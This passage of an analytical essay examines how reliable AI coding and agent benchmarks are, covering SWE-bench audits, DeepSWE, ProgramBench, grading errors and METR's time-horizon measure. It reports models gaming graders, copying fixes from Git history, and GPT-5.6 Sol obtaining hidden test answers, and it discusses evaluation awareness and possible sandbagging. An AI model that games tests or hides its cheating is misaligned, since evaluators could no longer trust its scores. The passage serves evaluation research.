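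Liu and colleagues' count of unsolved tasks also suggests that fewer were impossible. They found 51 tasks that none of their top ten agents solved, but Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks in total, so it passed at least 20 of those 51.

Memory probably explains only part of the rise above 83.6%. That figure was never a firm ceiling, because the 82 faulty tasks can't all have been impossible. The total score doesn't show how much of the rise came from memory. To find out, someone would have to read the successful attempts at those tasks and look for details that neither the issue nor the code could have supplied.

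Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that the 93.9% simply meant Verified was now saturated, as all benchmarks eventually are. He said his team had already released successors such as CodeClash and AlgoTune, and that developers with lower scores still had room to improve on Verified.

Another reader replied that OpenAI had objected to wrong tests and memorised fixes, not to saturation. Those faults were already affecting scores at 80%, so a five-point gap between two agents on Verified may reflect better programming or better recall of Django's release notes. Press's general point explains why even a sound test eventually needs replacing, but not why this one became hard to interpret before its scores reached the top.

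### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had already tried to correct these weaknesses with *SWE-Bench Pro*. They work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data. Their test has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 858 are private so that testers can later check for overfitting, and 276 come from code that Scale bought from startups.

SWE-bench Pro took its public set from projects with copyleft licences, expecting AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. These licences generally require people who distribute modified versions to share the source code on the same terms. This choice seems to have helped only partly. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no complete fix reproduced word for word, but Anthropic saw some signs of memorisation in Pro.

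The tasks are also larger. The average human fix changes 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only one or two lines changed.

To prevent another problem like `get_annotation`, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. One task is to make Google Books a data source for Open Library, a catalogue of the world's books. Its requirements specify the new source's label, the name of a function and when the software should query Google.

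With these additions, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks in one experiment, compared with 8.4% when it had only the problem statement. About two-thirds of its successes therefore depended on details that a bug report wouldn't normally contain. Supplying those details makes the grading fairer, but it also leaves the agent with fewer design decisions than an engineer would face.

Scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. That makes progress look faster than it was, because the starting figure comes from runs of GPT-5 with a spending limit of $2 per task. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under that limit and 41.8% in the main results of Deng and colleagues, who mention no limit for those runs. Measured from the top score in those results, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43.6%, the rise is 37 points instead of 57.

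### The audit of Pro

OpenAI's second audit began with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two separate reviews followed. In one, agents built on OpenAI's Codex ran the tests and explored the code, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five engineers judged each flagged task and marked 249 as broken.

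Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little. Some task descriptions left out things that the tests required, and others were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions an Open Library task whose description calls for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

The counts could be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. They could also be too high, because reviewers who see only suspicious tasks may come to expect faults.

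The same calculation as for Verified gives another result that looks impossible. The table compares each count of broken tasks with Claude Mythos 5's score.

| | Verified | Pro, agents' count | Pro, engineers' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score if no broken task can be passed | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
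| Broken tasks it must have passed | at least 59 | at least 56 | at least 105 |

Lenient tests explain part of the discrepancy on Pro. They were the engineers' most common complaint on about 69 tasks (9.4%). Even if Mythos 5 passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 others that the engineers considered broken.

### How a broken task can raise a score

A test can be too strict and reject working solutions, or too lenient and accept ones that don't do what the task asked. In one Pro task, the main feature is letting people register on a forum with an invitation token and no email address. Both of the tests supply an email address, so an agent could pass without implementing that feature.

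Agents can also find the answer in a project's saved history. Programmers track changes with Git, which stores every version of a project. If testers copy a project without trimming this history, the copy can include the later version that contains the human fix. The Decoder reports that the firm Artificial Analysis found models copying solutions this way and dropped Pro from its coding index in June. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new model for scientific work, describes changing Pro's official setup to prevent this. Epoch AI deletes the later history when it runs Verified.

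Copying also gets an agent past tests that are too strict, because the human fix contains every name they expect.

Strict and lenient tests don't cancel out. Datacurve, a company with a rival test, estimated that Pro's tests reject 25% of correct solutions and accept 8% of incorrect ones. If an agent really solves a share $p$ of the tasks, and those error rates apply to every agent, then

$$\text{reported score} = 0.75\,p + 0.08\,(1-p)$$

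| Share really solved | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 24% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 100% | 75% |

Weak agents score higher than they should and strong agents score lower. This shrinks the measured gap between any two agents by a third, so it takes more tasks to tell them apart.

Under the formula, no agent can score above 75%, but Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so the error rates can't be the same for every agent. An agent that remembers or guesses what the tests expect will have fewer correct solutions rejected, which will account for part of its lead over other agents. The rates are also rough, because Datacurve sampled 30 tasks and used a language model to decide which solutions were correct.

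### Auditors with something to gain

OpenAI audits tests on which its own models compete. In the spring, before Mythos Preview appeared, its GPT-5.4 narrowly led on Pro with 57.7%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.4%. By June, Anthropic listed Mythos 5 at 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. OpenAI recommended Pro when its models were competitive on it and withdrew the recommendation when they were more than 20 points behind.

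The findings are fairly credible despite their awkward timing. OpenAI's first audit criticised Verified, which OpenAI had helped to create, and its contamination probe included one of its own models. Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro before the second audit came out. The tasks are public, so anyone can check whether a test requires two spaces.

Still, the choice of test affects which system appears to be ahead. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its coding index, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points, according to The Decoder. That put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at 73, though Claude Fable 5 came first with 77.

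### DeepSWE

Datacurve's interest differs from OpenAI's. The company produces training data for coding models and needs a way to check whether the data works, according to a conference summary from AI Engineer (2026). It would benefit if developers adopted its test and then wanted data for similar work.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. People wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model can't have learned them from a merged pull request. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* gives the example of extending a small programming language so that users can take every second or third item from a list. The average solution is 668 lines long, more than five times Datacurve's count for Pro.

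The grading programs were also written by hand, and according to Epoch AI they check what the finished software does, not how the agent built it. Datacurve's own audit put their error rates at around 1% or less. If independent testers find the same, that is a considerable improvement on Pro.

In the early *DeepSWE* results, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, compared with 58% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Gemini 3 Flash. By September 2026, the highest score on Mercor's *DeepSWE* leaderboard was 71.4%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, which covers 68 systems, lists the test as not saturated. But with only 113 tasks, chance could move a score near 70% by about eight points either way, so the test can't reliably rank agents with similar scores.

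Its protection against contamination will also weaken. The 113 tasks were newly written to avoid fixes already on GitHub, but they are now public, and the training data of later models may include them or discussions of their solutions.

### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) moved further from the original design. The team, mostly at Meta, includes John Yang and Ofir Press, who also worked on SWE-bench. An agent gets a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

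To make the tests, agents feed the original program many different inputs and record what it does. The more than 248,000 tests compare only behaviour, so the agents being tested can organise the code and name its functions however they like. The source code of the originals is public, and a model may remember parts of it. But Yang and colleagues found that models, unlike the human programmers, tend to put everything in one large file, which is some evidence against wholesale copying.

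In the early results, no model produced a program that passed every test. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did best under a more lenient standard, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. In June, Anthropic reported scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5, depending on how many sessions it had for each program. Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%.

Anthropic's figure is the share of hidden tests passed, while the 3% is the share of programs that reach a fixed standard. An agent that passed 93% of the tests on every program would score 93% by the first method and zero by the second. The first is better for tracking gradual improvement, and the second is closer to what someone needs to replace the original program.

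Fable 5 has no separate score because its safeguards against cyberattacks block it from reconstructing compiled programs. The new tests also have faults. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because, in each, the original program scored below 90% on tests made from its own behaviour.

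## Do agents' scores show real success at the task?

In 34 of ProgramBench's tasks, a program failed tests made from its own behaviour, so the fault must be in the tests. Exams have faults too, but marking a multiple-choice exam only means comparing letters, while an agent's grader has to judge changes to a database, a website or a folder of code. Several results may be acceptable, and the person who wrote the grader may have thought of only one. The environment can also break, for instance when a website changes its layout, and the agent's tools may let it reach the answers or the grader.

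Agent benchmarks aren't more faulty overall than question-and-answer benchmarks. In their automated audit, Wang and colleagues found major faults in 20.6% of the tasks in agent and tool-use benchmarks, compared with 41.5% in medical benchmarks and 13.2% in mathematics benchmarks. But faults in the environment were almost absent from question-and-answer benchmarks and more common where agents needed a complicated computer setup.

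### Three kinds of grading error

A grader can pass an attempt that failed. Some τ-bench customers ask for something the airline doesn't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

A grader can also fail a successful attempt. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, asks for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the grader checks for drug names such as Foscarnet. An agent that follows the instructions therefore fails. Tu and colleagues used a language model to find this mismatch, which several rounds of human review had missed.

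The remaining error is gaming, in which an agent passes the grader without doing the task. For a few τ-bench tasks, the grader checks only that certain text appears somewhere in the reply, so an agent could pass by sending the customer the entire database.

Gaming and false passes both depend on a weak grader, but gaming also involves the agent's behaviour. Correcting the grader fixes a false pass permanently but may not stop gaming, because the agent may look for a weakness in the next grader.

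### Ten benchmarks and a checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned such problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether each task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether a pass means that the agent did the task, and whether the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld, and found flaws in the tasks of seven, the grading of seven, and the reporting of all ten.

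They then measured the effect of some of the faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible requests | A silent agent scores 38% |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | Scores up to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics processors) | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
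| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents can alter the test files | An agent can score 100% without doing any job |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The 38% and the 100% show what an agent could score without doing the work, so they don't measure the error in any real agent's score. GPT-4o's 35% on the airline tasks was lower than the silent agent's score, but it may have earned many of its passes on requests that were possible. Testers should still run a do-nothing agent first, because without that baseline a reader would take 35% as evidence of some skill.

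The KernelBench figure is closer to a real error, because Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that an earlier study had reported as correct. The OSWorld figure is probably an upper limit. It equals the share of broken tasks, so the error is that large only if the agent would have passed all 13 of them had the websites not changed.

Small errors can change a ranking considerably. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that wrong fixes could pass the tests on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. This made 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard incorrect, because agents near the top have similar scores.

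The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of security skills. One of the benchmark's graders looked for a trace of the right action in a log without checking that the action had worked, which had raised scores by 32.5 points. One of the checklist's recommendations is to look for odd patterns in trial runs. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and there may be a shortcut if they succeed only on hard tasks.

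### Rereading 150 failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examines 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately judged each attempt from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed in some way, without seeing the models' verdicts.

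The final count was 23 wrong verdicts, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the grader marked it as a failure. In one of these, a WebArena agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. In the other seven cases, the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery.

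The rate of wrong verdicts varied with the type of grader. The team found none in 24 attempts on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, but five in 23 on WebArena. AssistantBench also had five in 23, all on tasks that were broken, partly because search engines had stopped working or required the agent to prove it was human. With samples this small, the differences between benchmarks are uncertain.

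The verdicts also depend on the reviewer. Of the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, each model or group judged between 7.7% and 20.2% wrong. Without screenshots, the two models changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts and found about 40% fewer cases of rejected success. A benchmark that publishes only text logs is therefore harder to check.

An error rate of 15.3% among failures doesn't mean that scores are 15.3 points too low. If the same rates applied to every agent, and every recorded pass were genuine, an agent with a recorded score $s$ would have a corrected score of

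$$\frac{s + 0.107\,(1-s)}{1 - 0.047\,(1-s)}$$

The corrected score adds the successes that the grader rejected to the numerator and removes the broken tasks from the denominator. A score of 40% would become about 48%, and 80% would become about 83%. This calculation wouldn't change the order of the agents, but the actual order could change because agents may fail on different faulty tasks. The team didn't recalculate any rankings. They also examined only failures, so they couldn't tell how many passes were undeserved.

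The rates will probably change as agents improve. Suppose five tasks in a set of 100 are impossible. They make up 10% of the failures of an agent that passes 50 tasks, but half of the failures of an agent that passes 90. A better agent's remaining failures are therefore weaker evidence of its limits.

### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tests. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. On METR's standard scaffold, the detected cheating rate was higher than for any other public model it had tested. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem.

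METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The result depended mostly on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
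| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable.

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they leave out those attempts, and 70% if they count cheating as success. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks could be longer than the model's horizon, equal to it or shorter than it, depending on how testers count the cheating.

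METR also had few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in its set, 31 would take a person at least eight hours (METR, 2026), so a few attempts could change the estimate a lot. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Evaluators can count attempts in which a model cheated as failures, count them as successes, or leave them out, but none of these options shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting them as failures makes the score too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out makes the score too high if the model cheated mainly on tasks it found hard.

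METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research work. This conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI, which made the model, supplied those scores and had to approve the report before publication. METR says the approval requirement didn't change its conclusions.

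METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect a model's cheating rate, so a different tester might see more or less cheating from the same model.

### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment it was working in. This is related to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The clues can be simple, unrealistic details, such as a customer with an unusually tidy problem or an airline with exactly 500 users.

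A model that recognises a test might follow rules more carefully than it would in real use, which would make its safety score too favourable. It might also hold back, which would make its capability score too low. When METR tested GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

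Counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested can underestimate its awareness, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. A low count therefore doesn't show that the model mistook the test for real use.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models and found that the measures were only weakly related. One is based on a signal of the test in the model's internal activity. Another is whether the model can tell tests from ordinary use, which depended largely on whether the text was formatted like a benchmark. A third is the effect of rewriting the model's instructions. Telling models that they were in a test helped weak ones and hurt strong ones trained to follow instructions.

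A single percentage for awareness therefore means little unless the tester says which of these it measures. It also can't be used to correct a capability score. An explicit cue has opposite effects on weak and strong models, so a correction worked out on one model could make another's score less accurate.

METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But it worries about how to interpret a later model that shows much less cheating, because the model may have become more honest or training may have taught it to avoid detection. METR says a test before release can't determine which, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

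### Worse grading or cheaper audits?

This evidence could mean that more capable agents make automatic grading less reliable, or that they make faults easier to find. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) supports both readings. Its coding agents found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and could get near-perfect scores on most of them without solving a task. But its repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10% on four of the benchmarks.

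If even 10% of a benchmark's tasks can be gamed, an agent that games the grader could score up to ten percentage points higher than an equally capable one that doesn't. The leading agents on many benchmarks are closer together than that, so gaming could change their ranking.

The case for cheaper audits is strongest for mistakes in the tasks and graders themselves. The bioinformatics audit by Tu and colleagues cost about 30 cents per task, and its five models together found 83.3% of the problems that experts had independently identified. The models also found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped check it before release.

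These audits still need human review. When experts checked 56 of the major faults reported by Wang and colleagues, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. An automatic repair based on an unconfirmed fault could damage a sound task.

Agents' attempts at a task also help auditors find its faults. When Wang and colleagues' auditor could read only the task, it found on average about half of the major faults that it found when it could also read the agents' attempts. Each new agent that takes a test therefore gives auditors more evidence, including any solutions that the test's designers didn't expect.

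But designing a good test is harder than finding faults in one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. One of METR's tasks required models to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

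For ordinary mistakes, the cheaper audits probably matter more, provided that benchmark makers use them and people check the findings. Gaming is harder to deal with. METR detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating but still couldn't produce a reliable estimate, because knowing that an attempt is invalid doesn't show how the model would have done without cheating. To find out, testers have to close the loophole and run the model again, and a more capable model may find another loophole.

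## Can task length serve as one lasting scale of capability?

Each time developers abandon a test, the record of progress starts again. The same model, OpenAI's o3, scored 53% on the first version of the ARC puzzles and 3% on the second, so the drop came entirely from the change in puzzles. For the same reason, nobody can tell how much models have improved by comparing a GLUE score from 2019 with a Terminal-Bench score from 2026.

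METR measured tasks by the time a skilled person needs to do them, which doesn't depend on any one test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Testers can then add and remove tasks without starting a new record of results, because an old 20-minute task and a new 20-hour task fit on the same scale.

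METR chose task length because of how agents were failing in early 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that accompanied METR's paper, reported that agents seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. The time a task takes a human also strongly predicted whether a model would complete it.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

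To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

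According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first try a model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before anyone calculates a result.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. It gives the chance $p$ that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$:

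$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The values of $h$ and $\beta$ are chosen to best fit the model's results. Each task in a large family of similar tasks counts for less, so 20 variants of one exercise have less influence than 20 separate exercises.

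Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. For $p$ to be 0.8, the exponential term has to equal a quarter, so $\beta$ times the number of doublings below the horizon must be $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and four hours halved 2.3 times is about 48 minutes. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which turns a slope of 0.6 into 0.87.)

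The gap can be even wider for real models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Older models had about the same 80% horizon, so anyone who needed an agent to succeed four times out of five would have noticed little progress, even though Opus 4.5 held the record at 50%.

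The horizon describes how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on each two-hour task. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, the model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

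A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where every repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### How fast does the horizon grow?

Task length allows very different models to be compared on one chart. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists task lengths of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. No fixed benchmark could have covered that range, since GPT-3.5 would have scored close to zero on tasks useful for testing GPT-5.

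In METR's first dataset, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the measure, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53. Some of the old tasks had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly graded. The table gives the doubling times METR calculated with each version, with my conversions to growth per year in brackets.

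| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times) | 197 days (3.6 times) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times) | 131 days (6.9 times) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10 times) | 89 days (17 times) |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR didn't rerun the oldest models, so both versions share those points. In the other rows, the new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. The starting year matters far more. A line fitted from 2019 implies that the horizon will grow less than fourfold in a year, while one fitted from 2024 implies 17-fold growth.

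The revision also cut the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, while raising GPT-5's by 55%. Most of this came from the changed set of tasks and from chance, and little came from METR's new evaluation software. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. If so, tasks that take a person equally long can differ in difficulty for a model, even though human time was supposed to account for difficulty. Adding tasks extends the record, but it can also change existing estimates.

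### Running out of hard tasks

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, testers need tasks that it fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. But people had been successfully timed on only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the original 14, and the lengths of the rest were estimated.

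Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that METR first put the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours. A correction on 3 March lowered this to about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

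The correction concerned the slope. METR's fitting program had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model's estimated horizon depends heavily on the slope. If a model completes 77% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours with a slope of 0.6 but eight hours with a slope of 0.4. Results on long tasks would show which slope is right, but METR had too few of them. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

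A METR researcher then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same runs. METR reports these results for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only the private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

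The second row credits Opus 4.6 with a better record than it really had, yet its 50% horizon falls by a quarter. Under the formula, a strong model should pass very short tasks almost every time, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve and move its 50% point out to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours, as one would expect. Still, because the measure can fall when a model does better, it needs careful handling near the edge of its range.

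The private-task figure depends on very few tasks. About 15% of the set is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on several of them, and those gains account for almost all of the difference between 7 and 12 hours. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also good at other tasks where the aim is to keep improving a number, so the gains may well be real. Even so, a handful of tasks can move the horizon by nearly five hours, so it can't support fine comparisons between models.

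All of these estimates fall inside the published interval. METR's researcher thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of formula, and I think the table supports that. The formula matters most where there are too few tasks to determine the curve.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still had no published horizon then, and by June the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR counted the model's cheating. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the runs that had passed tasks longer than eight hours.

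*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by someone at METR in spring 2026, already expressed doubt that the organization could make suitable new software tasks fast enough to measure agents through the end of the year. By then, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons would have suggested.

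### Objections to the tasks and the people

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are too unlike real work. Much of the support for this comes from METR's own paper. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake.

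METR accepts most of this. It compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who has never seen the project, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points.

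That is a good reply to a reader who takes 12 hours as a fact about office work, but it is less helpful to a forecaster, who needs to know whether the gap between clean and messy tasks stays constant. If it does, messy work follows the same curve a few years later, but if the gap grows, the chart becomes less relevant as the measured task lengths rise. Still, Witkin goes too far in saying that it is hard to name anything of substance we learn from the measure. It ranks models from a six-year period in a sensible order, and human time does predict which tasks they fail.

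Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased group of METR's peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from universities ranked in the world's top 100. This description addresses concerns about their competence, but not about the group's small size and lack of variety. A wider group of programmers might have taken longer, which would have given every model a longer horizon.

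METR treats each task's human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much such problems matter. Including the uncertainty in the times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

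The trend is more reliable than the individual figures because an error changes the growth rate only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. If everyone METR hired were twice as fast as a typical programmer, every task would look half as long and every model's horizon would be half what it should be, but the horizons would still grow at the same rate.

METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them sooner. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the newest models would get horizons that are too low, so growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

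Errors in the human times can bias the horizons in either direction. Counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that defeated several people is probably harder than you would infer from the time of the one who finished it. METR also found an effect in the other direction. It calculates that 80% of times from single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks with the longest recorded times include some whose times came out too long by chance. Correcting for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by perhaps 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that its simulations are also consistent with no correction. I wouldn't assume that the two effects cancel out.

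Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* also objects that too few tasks decide the result. The Decoder refers readers to it and says that the test covers only 14 samples. The full set had 170 tasks at the time, so 14 can only be the number in the range of task lengths that mattered for the leading models. A developer who trained on similar tasks could raise its model's score without making it better at much else. METR keeps most tasks private, has added longer ones and publishes its wide confidence intervals, but the RE-Bench results show that the weakness remained in version 1.1, even if nobody exploited it.

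### The November 2026 update

METR next tried to extend the scale on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published an update on abilities that matter for AI research. The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The earlier chart had shown a doubling about every four months, or about eightfold in a year.

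Human completion times are harder to measure for very long tasks. Paying several experts to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive, and some will give up. If METR has to estimate the lengths, and the estimates are as rough as before, a task labelled as 100 hours could easily take 25 hours or 400. That is an error of two doublings in either direction, equal to eight months of progress at the recent pace.

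The update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models assessed philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar set of rated arguments in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

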